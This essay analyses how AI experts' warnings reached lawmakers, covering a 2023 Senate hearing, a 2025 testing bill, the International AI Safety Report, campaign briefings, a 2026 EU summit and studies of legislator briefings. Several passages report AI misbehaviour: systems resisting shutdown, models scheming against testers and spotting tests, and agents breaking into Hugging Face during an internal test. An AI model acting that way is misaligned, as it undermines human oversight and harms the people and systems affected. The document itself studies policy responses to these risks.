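Russell gave no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people in every relevant way, but said that many researchers saw it on the horizon. In the full version of his testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach it. He thought that researchers still needed several breakthroughs, for example in planning over long periods, and that nobody could predict when they would come. But he warned against relying on the delay. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford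 dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and by Russell's account Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

Russell said he supported the ideas the senators had already discussed, and added four more:

- People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being.
- Every system should have a kill switch, which the provider must use if the system copies itself or breaks into other computers.
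- The government should remove from the market any system that breaks the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

He didn't expect any agency to match the money going into AGI, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month. A recall could bankrupt a company, so the threat of one would push companies to spend their own money on understanding their systems. This is a clever solution, but it depends on the government noticing the violation, and it works badly for a model that people have already downloaded.

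None of the three witnesses opposed new regulation. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about the risks of releasing its LLaMA model, but nobody from Meta was there to defend open release when the witnesses criticised it.

### What the senators asked

The record lists five of the subcommittee's eleven members as present, and only four of them spoke. Kennedy, who had asked about reforms in May, is not listed, so he apparently didn't hear Russell propose a kill switch at the hearing, though he may have read the proposal before he wrote his AI Emergency Button Act.

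Blumenthal had just called the witnesses' warnings a siren, but his first question was about the 2024 election. Amodei suggested hidden watermarks in AI-generated content and a law requiring visible labels. Bengio wanted social media accounts restricted to people who had proved their identity. Russell said AI could write disinformation tailored to each of a million people "before lunch".

The senators pressed hardest on familiar subjects. Hawley got Amodei to agree that Google had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for at least a tenth of the company, then asked repeatedly whether Google would build Claude into its search engine. When Russell compared labels on fake videos to the rules for credit card advertising, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told him that a credit card was nothing like a false report of a nuclear explosion. He then suggested a big red frame around machine-made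 images, which a committee could write down as a rule. He might not have offered it if she had accepted his first answer.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and Russell said no. She also complained that a singer had to refresh a Spotify country playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. When she asked how musicians would earn a living, Russell said he was not an expert on copyright and recommended a colleague who was.

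Only Blumenthal asked about loss of control. In the second round of questions he said of superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away." The witnesses had not agreed on this. Bengio had given a range that included decades, Russell had given no date, and Amodei's estimate of two or three years referred mainly to biological weapons. Bengio gently corrected Blumenthal, saying it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

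Blumenthal seems to have partly misunderstood the mechanism as well. In his opening statement he described an AI "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". Bengio's written argument about shutdown is more worrying because nobody has to program the resistance. No senator asked the witnesses to explain the argument, so it was barely mentioned in the oral hearing.

Bengio then said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely to appear. Nobody asked how he had worked this out, or how Amodei had projected the progress of Anthropic's models two or three years ahead. Amodei also told Hawley that the company doesn't train on publicly available information. He almost certainly misspoke, since chatbots learn from enormous amounts of public text, but no senator questioned it.

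Elections took up about 14 percent of the discussion, loss of control 12 percent, China and the supply of chips 10 percent, and workers 7 percent. These figures are rough shares of the lines in the hearing record, from the first question to the adjournment, because the record has no timings. The figure for loss of control includes shutdown mechanisms and defences against criminals who use AI, because the witnesses discussed them together. Much of the rest was about ownership of AI companies, privacy, scams and open models.

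China came up mainly through Hawley, who asked how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Russell had visited China the month before and thought Americans slightly overstated the threat from its AI companies. He said state security was the main customer of about 40 of the 50 leading start-ups at an event there. Hawley also brought up Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Blumenthal had called the loss of jobs potentially one of the worst nightmares, but nobody asked how many jobs AI might eliminate.

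Some of the ideas came from the senators and shouldn't be credited to the witnesses. Blumenthal pointed out that airlines have to report accidents but AI companies don't, then asked whether the witnesses would favour a similar duty. They nodded, as they had when he asked them to support private rights of action, which let people sue companies themselves.

In his last round, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately, the most useful question of the hearing for anyone drafting a bill. Russell chose creating an agency and removing rule-breaking systems from the market, Bengio heavy spending on safety, and Amodei testing and audits.

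### How testimony can enter a law

Political scientists disagree about whether hearings inform laws or mainly let members display their views to voters, which is called position-taking. *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) tests this by comparing a bill's text before and after a hearing, then using a language model to judge which statements could have led to each change. It distinguishes five pathways, and the July hearing contains a possible example of most of them.

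- Direct language means that lawmakers adopt a witness's words almost exactly. The closest case is Russell's right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. Under the September framework, users would have "a right to an affirmative notice" of the same thing.
- Technical details are numbers, thresholds or procedures from the testimony. Bengio suggested a threshold of computing power, though he named no figure.
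- Problem framing means that a witness's description of the problem shapes the approach. In their 2025 bill, Hawley and Blumenthal define loss of control partly as an AI system pursuing goals its designers did not intend, as Bengio had described it.
- Solution approach means that lawmakers follow a witness's general method. Amodei argued that regulators would be working blind until they could measure the dangers, and the 2025 bill would begin with a testing programme.
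- A conceptual framework is a theory that organises a whole law. Bengio's four conditions for major harm could have served as one, but neither the framework nor the bill follows them.

Bosley and colleagues also score each statement from 0 to 3 on how early it raised an idea, how much it added, and how closely it matches the final text. Russell's proposed right to know would get a 2 or 3 for matching the final text, but only a 1 for timing, because IBM's witness had made the same point in May.

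The timing score can mislead if it covers only one hearing. Russell was the first witness on 25 July to propose a kill switch, so he would score 3. But he wrote that he had taken the idea from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Hickok and Rotenberg's organisation, published in 2018.

Bosley and colleagues have so far tried the method on only one bill, about nuclear waste, and they say it needs validation before wider use. They found that testimony influenced the bill mostly through problem framing, and took this as support for the view that committees really deliberate. But they acknowledge that members who only want to impress voters would also favour problem framing. Their better evidence is that the testimony matched technical changes to the bill but not its symbolic parts.

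Their method also needs a bill that existed before the hearing, and there was none in July 2023. The table therefore compares the witnesses' recommendations with what others had already proposed, and then with two later documents. These are the framework, as worded in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), and a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

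| Recommendation | Witnesses | Raised before they spoke? | Framework, 2023 | Bill, 2025 | Closest pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new agency | Bengio, Russell | Yes: Altman, Marcus | Yes | Only as an option to study | Solution approach |
| Licences for developers | Bengio, Russell | Yes: Altman | Yes | Only as an option to study | Solution approach |
| Tests before release, outside audits | All three | Yes: Altman, Marcus | Yes | Partly: compulsory tests, no pass mark | Solution approach |
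| Right to know one is dealing with AI | Russell | Yes: Montgomery | Yes | No | Direct language |
| Access to data for researchers | Russell | Yes: Blumenthal, an earlier bill | Yes | No | Solution approach |
| Legal liability | Bengio | Yes: Hawley, Blumenthal | Yes | No | Solution approach |
| A secure supply chain | Amodei | Yes: chip export controls of 2022 | Partly: export controls | No | Solution approach |
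| Registration above a computing threshold | Bengio, in writing | Partly: Altman, by capability | Partly: registration, no threshold | Partly: a threshold for compulsory testing | Technical details |
| A kill switch | Russell | Yes: Microsoft's "safety brakes" | The phrase only | No, but tests cover resistance to shutdown | Problem framing |
| Removal from the market | Russell | Yes: Marcus | No | No | None |
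| No algorithms that decide to kill | Russell | Partly: Blumenthal, on nuclear weapons | No | No | None |
| Public money for safety research | All three | Yes: Marcus | No | Partly: the testing programme | Solution approach |
| An international body or treaty | Bengio, Russell | Yes: Altman, Marcus | No | No | None |
| Limits on open release of powerful models | Bengio | Partly: the senators' letter to Meta | No | Partly: compulsory testing first | Solution approach |

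### What the matches are worth

The framework fully matches six of the fourteen recommendations, and people had raised all six before the witnesses spoke. This overlap could mean that the testimony influenced the senators, or that the chair invited witnesses he already agreed with. Blumenthal's opening list covers most of the six, but he had already read the written testimony and spoken to Amodei, so the witnesses may have influenced the list too. A draft of the framework from before the testimony arrived would help settle this.

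The most plausible example of the hearing influencing policy is a minor one. Hawley asked Amodei whether to restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei answered that he worried more about American products reaching people who should not have them. In the framework, the senators proposed limits on transferring models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, but no ban on Chinese components. Amodei may have helped to shift their focus from imports to exports. But the United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so the senators could easily have thought of these limits without him.

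The term "safety brakes" lost its original meaning between the hearing and the framework. At the hearing, Blumenthal used the term, which came from Microsoft, to describe what Russell wanted, a way to terminate an AI system. The framework uses it under the heading of protecting consumers and children, where the examples are telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those rights are useful, but they would not stop a system that was copying itself onto other computers. A program that searched for matching words would therefore wrongly count the framework's use of the term as a success for Russell.

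The framework's omissions are more revealing. It provides neither public money for safety research, which all three witnesses requested, nor agency investment in countermeasures, which Blumenthal himself had called for. It covers false images, elections and the protection of children, which the senators already cared about, but never mentions loss of control or extinction, the witnesses' most distinctive warning. One innocent explanation for these omissions is that a judiciary subcommittee writes liability rules more naturally than budgets or treaties.

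Hawley and Blumenthal did address loss of control two years later, in a bill they introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems for loss of control, use as weapons by adversaries, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the trained model on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

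The senators left out of their bill Amodei's recommendation that a model should have to pass its tests before release. A developer could take part in the testing, learn that its system had schemed against the testers, and legally release it the next day. The bill's ban also applies only to systems that leave the developer's custody, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

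The definition of loss of control includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would seem to qualify. The department would find such incidents in every model it tested and would need a narrower definition to learn anything about takeover.

The two years between the hearing and the bill make it harder to trace the bill back to Bengio. The bill sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations, in almost the same words as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Nobody at the July hearing talked about scheming, though Russell's written testimony mentions AI deceiving people about its intentions. The subcommittee also heard from former OpenAI and Google employees in September 2024 (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Any of these could have influenced the bill, and so could private meetings that left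 no record.

### What became of both proposals

Senator Blumenthal's office encouraged people to connect the testimony with the framework. Its *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023) noted that the announcement followed several hearings with industry and university leaders. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

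Senator Blumenthal said at another hearing the week after the announcement, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office). Congress never enacted the framework. Its central proposals, licensing and a new agency, remain in the 2025 bill only as options for the Department of Energy to consider.

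The bill has not fared better. The Senate referred it on the day it was introduced to the Commerce Committee, not to the Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee had heard Bengio and Russell testify. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it as a proposal in February 2026, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still showed the referral as its latest action in June. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

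## Following up: reports, repeated briefings and return visits

Elections end unfinished bills and also remove many of the legislators who heard the testimony. British voters chose a new House of Commons in July 2024, eight months after their government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Of the 650 members elected, 335 had never been members before, so a briefing given to every member at the time of the summit would have missed about half of the new House.

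Staff leave too, and their successors may not know which expert explained what. The technology and the experts' opinions also change. Hinton changed his mind about slowing AI down within seven months of testifying in Canada, but a senator who reads only the transcript of his testimony won't know that.

Warnings also lose their effect on people who stay in office. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted that year's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to Deník's *Ani Ukrajina, ani inflace. Úkolem číslo jedna je pro EU umělá inteligence*. She called the responsible development of AI the Commission's first priority. EU national leaders did not hold a summit on AI for another three years.

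The table compares three ways of keeping up the contact after a first meeting.

| Way of continuing | What it costs | Whom it reaches | Signs of routine without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing written assessment | Months of work by scores of experts, a paid secretariat, governments' support | Ministers, officials and legislative staff, but few ordinary members directly | New editions appear on time, and nobody drafting a bill uses them |
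| Repeated individual briefings | Salaries, and preparation for every meeting | Any legislator who agrees to meet | The number of meetings grows, but members who signed a statement do nothing further |
| Session with heads of government | Little money, but an invitation from the top and hours that leaders could spend on a war or a budget | People who direct ministries, but not the parliaments that vote on laws | Each session leads to another, and no official has to prepare a proposal |

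### The International AI Safety Report

Shortly before the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed that experts from the attending countries write a report on the state of AI science. He took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. The governments at Bletchley supported the plan, and Britain asked Bengio to chair the work. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

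More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A team of researchers under Bengio writes the text and has the final word on it, after comments from a panel of advisers nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement prevents governments from deleting findings they dislike, but it also means that no government has formally accepted the findings. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, TIME reported in February 2026. An American senator can still use the report, but a colleague who dislikes it can point out that the US government did not endorse it.

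The report recommends no particular policies. It describes what researchers know about each danger and how well the available safeguards work, and leaves legislators to decide what to do. A committee that wants proposals still has to ask witnesses for them.

A written assessment is much better than a hearing at recording disagreement. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That passage covers both Hinton's and LeCun's opinions. However, the writers did not say how many experts held each view, so a legislator can't tell whether the sceptics are a small minority or half the field.

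The 2026 edition described systems that had solved mathematical olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still failed at some simple tasks. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, a problem Kokotajlo later described to the US Senate.

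In February, Bengio and his colleagues still thought that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not prove them wrong, because they had defined loss of control as a situation with no clear way of regaining it, and people could still stop the agents. But a legislator who had read only the summary might reasonably have felt misled.

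A yearly report on AI can be out of date before it is published. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on several difficult tests, and Bengio added a note about it at the front. In autumn 2025 his team began publishing short updates between editions.

There is little evidence that legislators use the report. Bengio's session in India shows that it reached at least one minister, but nobody seems to have measured how many members of parliament have read even the summary. The first full edition ran to nearly 300 pages, so most members probably rely on staff to summarize it. Counting mentions in speeches would measure attention, but a committee that changed a clause in a bill or questioned a company because of a particular finding would be better evidence of use.

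The governments that commissioned the report have also become more interested in subjects other than safety. Fifteen months after Bletchley, the declaration from the Paris summit mentioned safety only three times, according to Politico's Pieter Haeck, quoted in The Week's *The AI arms race*. At the summit, European governments and companies committed around €200 billion to AI investments, which Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* calls the largest public-private investment in the world. Bengio's team had published the first full edition less than two weeks earlier, in time for the summit, but the hosts had planned a meeting mostly about other subjects.

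### Hinton and the British government

In September 2023 Bengio joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. He took on the report that November.

Hinton's contacts are much harder to trace. In May 2024 he told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him. He said he had told them that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was a good idea because he expected AI to take many ordinary jobs. He had left Google a year before, so the conversation may well have taken place in 2023, but there is no public record to confirm the date. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, a Romanian report based on one in The Telegraph, describes him as an unofficial adviser to the British government on AI.

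Hinton's best-documented advice to Downing Street was to introduce a basic income. This is a question of economics, which he has never claimed as his field, and Britain has not adopted the policy. He may also have warned the officials about loss of control, and Sunak did talk about the risk of extinction before the Bletchley summit. But Sunak did not need a private conversation with Hinton to learn about that risk, because hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the public statement on it in May 2023, and Sunak had responded within days.

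### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its staff write to individual legislators, ask for a meeting, explain the danger and invite them to sign a statement. The group's policy adviser Leticia García Martínez described the first months of this work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025).

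Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British legislators from several parties, usually with a colleague. A little over a third were members of the Commons, a similar share were members of the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with only staff present.

She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of these legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. Their staff knew slightly more. She thought the main obstacle was a lack of time. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. If she is right, a well-prepared visitor can make a difference just by doing reading that nobody in the office has time for. The lack of time also makes the office dependent on whoever visits, which is a reason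 for legislators to hear from someone who disagrees with ControlAI as well.

In December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That was about 6 percent of the roughly 1,750 members of the two Houses of Parliament and the three devolved legislatures. The group has since approached legislators in the same way in other countries, including the United States and Canada.

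These numbers show that a small organisation can get meetings with many legislators, and that a good number of them will sign a warning about superintelligence. They are weak evidence of whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Legislators chose whether to accept the invitation, and those already worried about AI had more reason to accept. There was no comparison group of legislators who weren't briefed, so nobody knows how many would have signed after only reading the news. Public concern about AI was also rising throughout the campaign.

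The statement was not hard for some members to sign. It asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, which Labour had made in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour member could agree with that part without understanding anything about loss of control. The part that described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security was harder to endorse, because it exposed members to ridicule, at least from colleagues who thought like LeCun.

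ControlAI could learn much more from the same meetings with little extra work. If 60 legislators agree to a briefing, its staff could draw lots to decide which 30 to brief first, then ask all 60 the same few questions before briefing the other 30. Randomised studies of briefings work similarly. The group could also report how many legislators it visited again and what they still remembered. The total number of people briefed doesn't distinguish members who forgot the briefing from those who went on to propose an amendment.

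### The EU's leaders in Dublin

A campaigner may need years to meet as many legislators as ControlAI has, and most legislators have little power on their own. On 13 November 2026, Hinton spoke to the leaders of all 27 EU countries in one morning, at an informal meeting. Leaders don't make laws at such meetings. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* (2026) describes the purpose as open political discussion and strategic reflection.

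António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, had set out the programme the week before in a letter that dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026) quotes at length. The leaders were to talk with Arthur Mensch of Mistral about how Europe could depend less on foreign suppliers and find the energy and money to build its own AI. They were to talk with Hinton about fundamental rights, children, democracy, market concentration, cybersecurity and how Europe could help govern the safety of advanced AI internationally. They would then discuss over lunch what Europe should do.

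Mensch therefore had one coherent subject, while Hinton had at least six, with the one he cares about most listed last. The official agenda for Hinton's session also included the labour market, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen*.

### What the guests told the leaders

Mensch told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead the AI race and now needed speed, funding and close coordination. His staff gave his remarks to AFP, whose report appears in Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Mistral would gain from the speed, funding and coordination he asked for. It had also refused to join Altman and Amodei in calling for slower development that year, and saw their appeals as an American tactic to protect a technological lead, according to Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*.

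Two of the leaders gave the main accounts of what Hinton told them. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister and the meeting's host, said Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation and had called Europe "the bastion of regulation" on AI. He added that Hinton had made clear he was a scientist, not a policy expert. Von der Leyen said Hinton had described "enormous risks", specifically "runaway AI", and had made a "strong call" for Europe to initiate global governance. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* reports both accounts. Neither leader mentions the 18-month timeline that Hinton had planned to raise, so it isn't clear whether he raised it. Știrile ProTV presents the timeline as a warning he gave the leaders, but it quotes words he spoke in Toronto two days earlier.

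Martin concluded that people had to "get in at the design stage" and make sure AI benefited mankind. This is close to Hinton's idea of maternal instincts for AI, but nothing in Martin's remarks suggests he understood how uncertain that idea is. He may have taken it as a matter of good engineering standards.

Von der Leyen had understood that Hinton was worried about losing control of AI, and she recalled a comparison made in the discussion to testing medicines before their release. But she already knew about the danger. She had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, and on her way into the Dublin meeting she told reporters that leaders would discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, caleaeuropeana.ro reports. Hinton's main request wasn't new to her either, as she had said in her 2023 speech that Europe should lead the way on a global framework for AI.

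She and Martin both connected Hinton's message with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Von der Leyen recalled that critics had said it would stifle innovation, and said that "we get a lot of praise" for it now, though she conceded that it was not perfect. Citing the law made a warning about the end of humanity more comfortable to hear, because it let the leaders feel that they had already started on the solution.

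### How the other leaders received Hinton

Andris Kulbergs, the prime minister of Latvia, said as he arrived at the summit that there were much more important things than AI, meaning who should represent Europe in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article, reports this and quotes a senior EU official who said, "We will not pretend to be AI experts." Another official said the discussion had moved back and forth between AI's threat to humanity's existence and its economic benefits. The leaders soon turned to Ukraine.

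Politico's reporters took this as a sign that Europe's leaders don't really believe in an AI catastrophe. That is a little unfair, because American envoys had met President Zelensky in Dublin the day before, and a Latvian prime minister has good reason to care who negotiates with Russia. But it does show that an AI expert who briefs national leaders competes for their attention with issues as pressing as those negotiations. By the end of the day the leaders had settled the membership of Europe's negotiating team and arranged to meet again on AI.

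Support for investment was broader and more specific than anything said about safety. French President Emmanuel Macron wrote afterwards that there was no time to lose, and that Europe should invest more and give its companies their first big contracts. He had supported Mistral for years, so his message is poor evidence that Mensch persuaded him. European leaders had also discussed AI with Macron in Paris in February 2025. Slovakia's president, Peter Pellegrini, said then that they had agreed to increase support for research and build large data centres, according to Pravda's *Musíme naskočiť na vlak umelej inteligencie, uviedol Pellegrini na stretnutí európskych lídrov*. Many of those present in Dublin therefore already knew what they wanted from the summit, although it was the first devoted to AI.

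### What came out of the meeting

Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for what she called tech sovereignty, The Brussels Times reports. About €30 billion of this was expected for seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, but a dispute over the next EU budget had delayed the plan, according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) adds that Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would invite European technology leaders to Paris.

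On safety, Costa said Europe's experience with the AI Act could help shape international standards, and named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to do this, according to infocom.gr (2026). Estonia and Finland had made a more practical suggestion in a letter before the summit, that the EU "establish EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents", Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* reports. After the Hugging Face attack, officials could start work on that quickly.

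| Subject | What leaders announced or proposed | Next step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Proposal to help finance at least €500 billion | Summit of 26–27 November | Xinhua |
| AI in industry | Work on five sectors under a special envoy, Jim Snabe | First results within two weeks | The Brussels Times |
| European technology companies | Meeting with Macron and Jetten | 2 December, Paris | Xinhua |
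| Jobs | Central theme of a summit with employers and unions | 2027 | infocom.gr |
| AI in general | Another discussion among the leaders | 5 February 2027, Alden Biesen | The Brussels Times |
| Global governance | Europe to promote standards in the G7, G20 and UN | No date reported | infocom.gr |
| Serious AI incidents | EU arrangements, proposed by Estonia and Finland | No date reported | Arab News |

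Most of the plans for money and industry had a date within three weeks, but the two subjects closest to Hinton's warning had none. A treaty takes longer to prepare than a meeting in Paris, so the missing dates don't show that the leaders ignored him. The difference also arose partly because the Commission had been working on investment for years and had proposals ready. Hinton asked the leaders for global governance without offering a text, a list of countries to approach or an official to take charge of it. Whoever arranges such a session could prepare these beforehand, so that a leader who agrees with the speaker can give an official a proposal the same afternoon.

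Costa had already planned for the leaders to return to AI before Hinton spoke, which makes their decision to do so weaker evidence of Hinton's influence. The week before, dnoticias.pt reported that they would take up AI again in 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in eastern Belgium, with only the date still to be set. Report's *Costa* (2026), an Azerbaijani account of the closing press conference, says participants agreed to revisit the subject in February.

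Costa looked back on Dublin in a speech in early December. *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*, in The Brussels Times, reports that he talked about investment, supply chains and clean energy, and said that AI raised questions about democracy, privacy, security, jobs and human dignity. The article does not mention loss of control, but that may mean little because he was giving a general speech at a farewell event. The agenda for 5 February will be a better test. If it includes a draft plan for international rules or for responding to AI incidents, somebody has worked on Hinton's subject since November. Inviting another famous scientist to tell the leaders that the risks are enormous would only repeat what von der Leyen already knew in 2023.

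## Testing whether legislators learn from experts

To find out whether Hinton taught von der Leyen anything in Dublin, someone would have had to question her before and after his talk, and ask the same questions of a similar leader who missed it. Political scientists have run similar studies with working legislators, mostly on subjects much less contested than AI.

### What would count as learning

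The clearest sign of learning is that a legislator answers a factual question more accurately than before. For example, Blumenthal would have learned Bengio's main point if he could now explain why an AI could resist shutdown without anyone programming it to.

A changed estimate is harder to interpret. A senator who raises her estimate of the risk of extinction from 1 to 10 percent after hearing Hinton has changed her mind. But nobody knows the right number, so nobody can say whether her new estimate is more accurate, and she might lower it again after hearing LeCun the next day.

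Senators' questions can also show whether they understand the subject. A senator who asks how a test before release would have stopped agents that escaped during a test must have followed the argument, while asking what keeps Hinton up at night requires no knowledge of AI. Readers could score the questions without knowing which senators attended a briefing, so that expectations about the briefing wouldn't affect the scores.

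Whether legislators use the information in later work matters most in practice. In *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues describe two ways to measure this in Congress. One is a survey, which the researchers gave to 80 congressional staff, about how staff use research, how much they value it and where they get their information. The other is to code the text of bills. Staff may exaggerate how much research they read, and a bill can contain the phrase "evidence-based" without any evidence behind it, so it helps to use both.

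Legislators' comments as they leave a briefing are much weaker evidence. Guests are polite about a speaker, politicians gain from looking informed, and those who accept an invitation were often already worried. ControlAI's count of legislators who signed its statement has the same weakness, since the signatories may also have been worried already. Senator Senior's admission that she had followed "maybe half" of Hinton's opening is more believable than praise would have been, because it did not make her look good.

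### Emails about AI policy

In a field experiment, researchers deal with these problems by randomly choosing which real legislators or offices receive some information, then comparing what the two groups do. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in everything except the information they received.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment most relevant to AI pioneers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, nearly all of them. Each office received one of six versions of a message about AI policy, with an invitation to an online seminar for legislators that December.

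Some offices received neutral facts about AI and a link to a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system. The comparison group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of the three kinds of message had two versions, one stressing economic and technological competition and the other stressing ethical and social effects.

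Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, seminar registrations and attendance. Compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. They treat these two results as equal, so the experiment doesn't show that stories work better than expert information. Whether the theme was economic or ethical made no difference either.

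These percentages are relative to the comparison group. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the background message, a rise of 34 percent would mean between 13 and 14 offices, not 44. Part of the rise may have little to do with AI, because the background message was about a think tank's history, which few people want to read about.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy also responded more, which suggests that legislators are most receptive to outsiders before their legislature has dealt with the subject.

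These results concern only attention. Nobody tested whether the people who clicked on the fact sheet understood it, and in many offices the person who clicked was probably an aide. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when they competed with far fewer messages about AI. Still, the result is useful to a witness like Hinton. In Ottawa, he could probably have kept the senators' interest while replacing part of his explanation of language models with the story of one AI system that did something its makers had forbidden.

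### Briefings in person

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether a conversation changes what legislators do. He worked with 76 of the 99 members of an unnamed state's lower house and used 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Each member received a private briefing on four bills chosen at random, and the other twelve served as the comparison. This gave him 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill, 304 of them with a briefing.

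Each briefing came with a one-page report on each bill, covering the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. One bill concerned a public scholarship that ends after a set number of credit hours. Military training courses counted towards the limit, so students who took them could lose two semesters of support. Fixing this would cost the state a little over $200,000 a year. All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting.

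Zelizer then checked which legislators had cosponsored each bill, meaning they had added their names to it as public supporters. Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills they were not briefed on and 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 point to nearly 10.

One very popular bill accounts for 56 of the 115 signatures. On the other fifteen bills, the signing rate calculated from Zelizer's tables was 3.6 percent without a briefing and 9.9 percent with one, so the briefing, a short talk and a sheet of paper, nearly tripled support.

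The sponsor of the popular bill had made a drafting mistake serious enough for powerful lobbyists to oppose the bill. Briefed legislators were 16 points less likely than unbriefed ones to cosponsor it, and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer finds this reassuring because it suggests that legislators hold back from a bill when they learn it has flaws. The result also makes it less likely that they cosponsored the other bills merely to please the person who briefed them.

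But the sponsor had already corrected the mistake by the floor debate, when he asked for signatures. Some legislators seem to have held back because of a fault the bill no longer had. This is weak evidence at most, because only 21 legislators were briefed on this bill and Zelizer singled it out after the fact. It is still a concern for anyone who briefs legislators on AI, because the facts about AI change much faster than the text of a veterans' bill.

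The briefings mainly influenced legislators who had often supported the same sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on other members. Zelizer concludes that the information increased polarization because it helped members find the positions they were already inclined to take. He also considered whether the briefings had merely told members that a bill existed. If so, they should have made little difference to bills that reached the floor, since every member hears about those, but the effect was about the same for those bills as for others.

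The dissertation describes a staff member of the veterans' caucus who gave the briefings, and in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* Zelizer says that he held the meetings himself. A researcher who hopes for a result may brief people more persuasively than an ordinary aide would. Zelizer recorded only what legislators signed and how they voted, so he had to infer that they had learned something.

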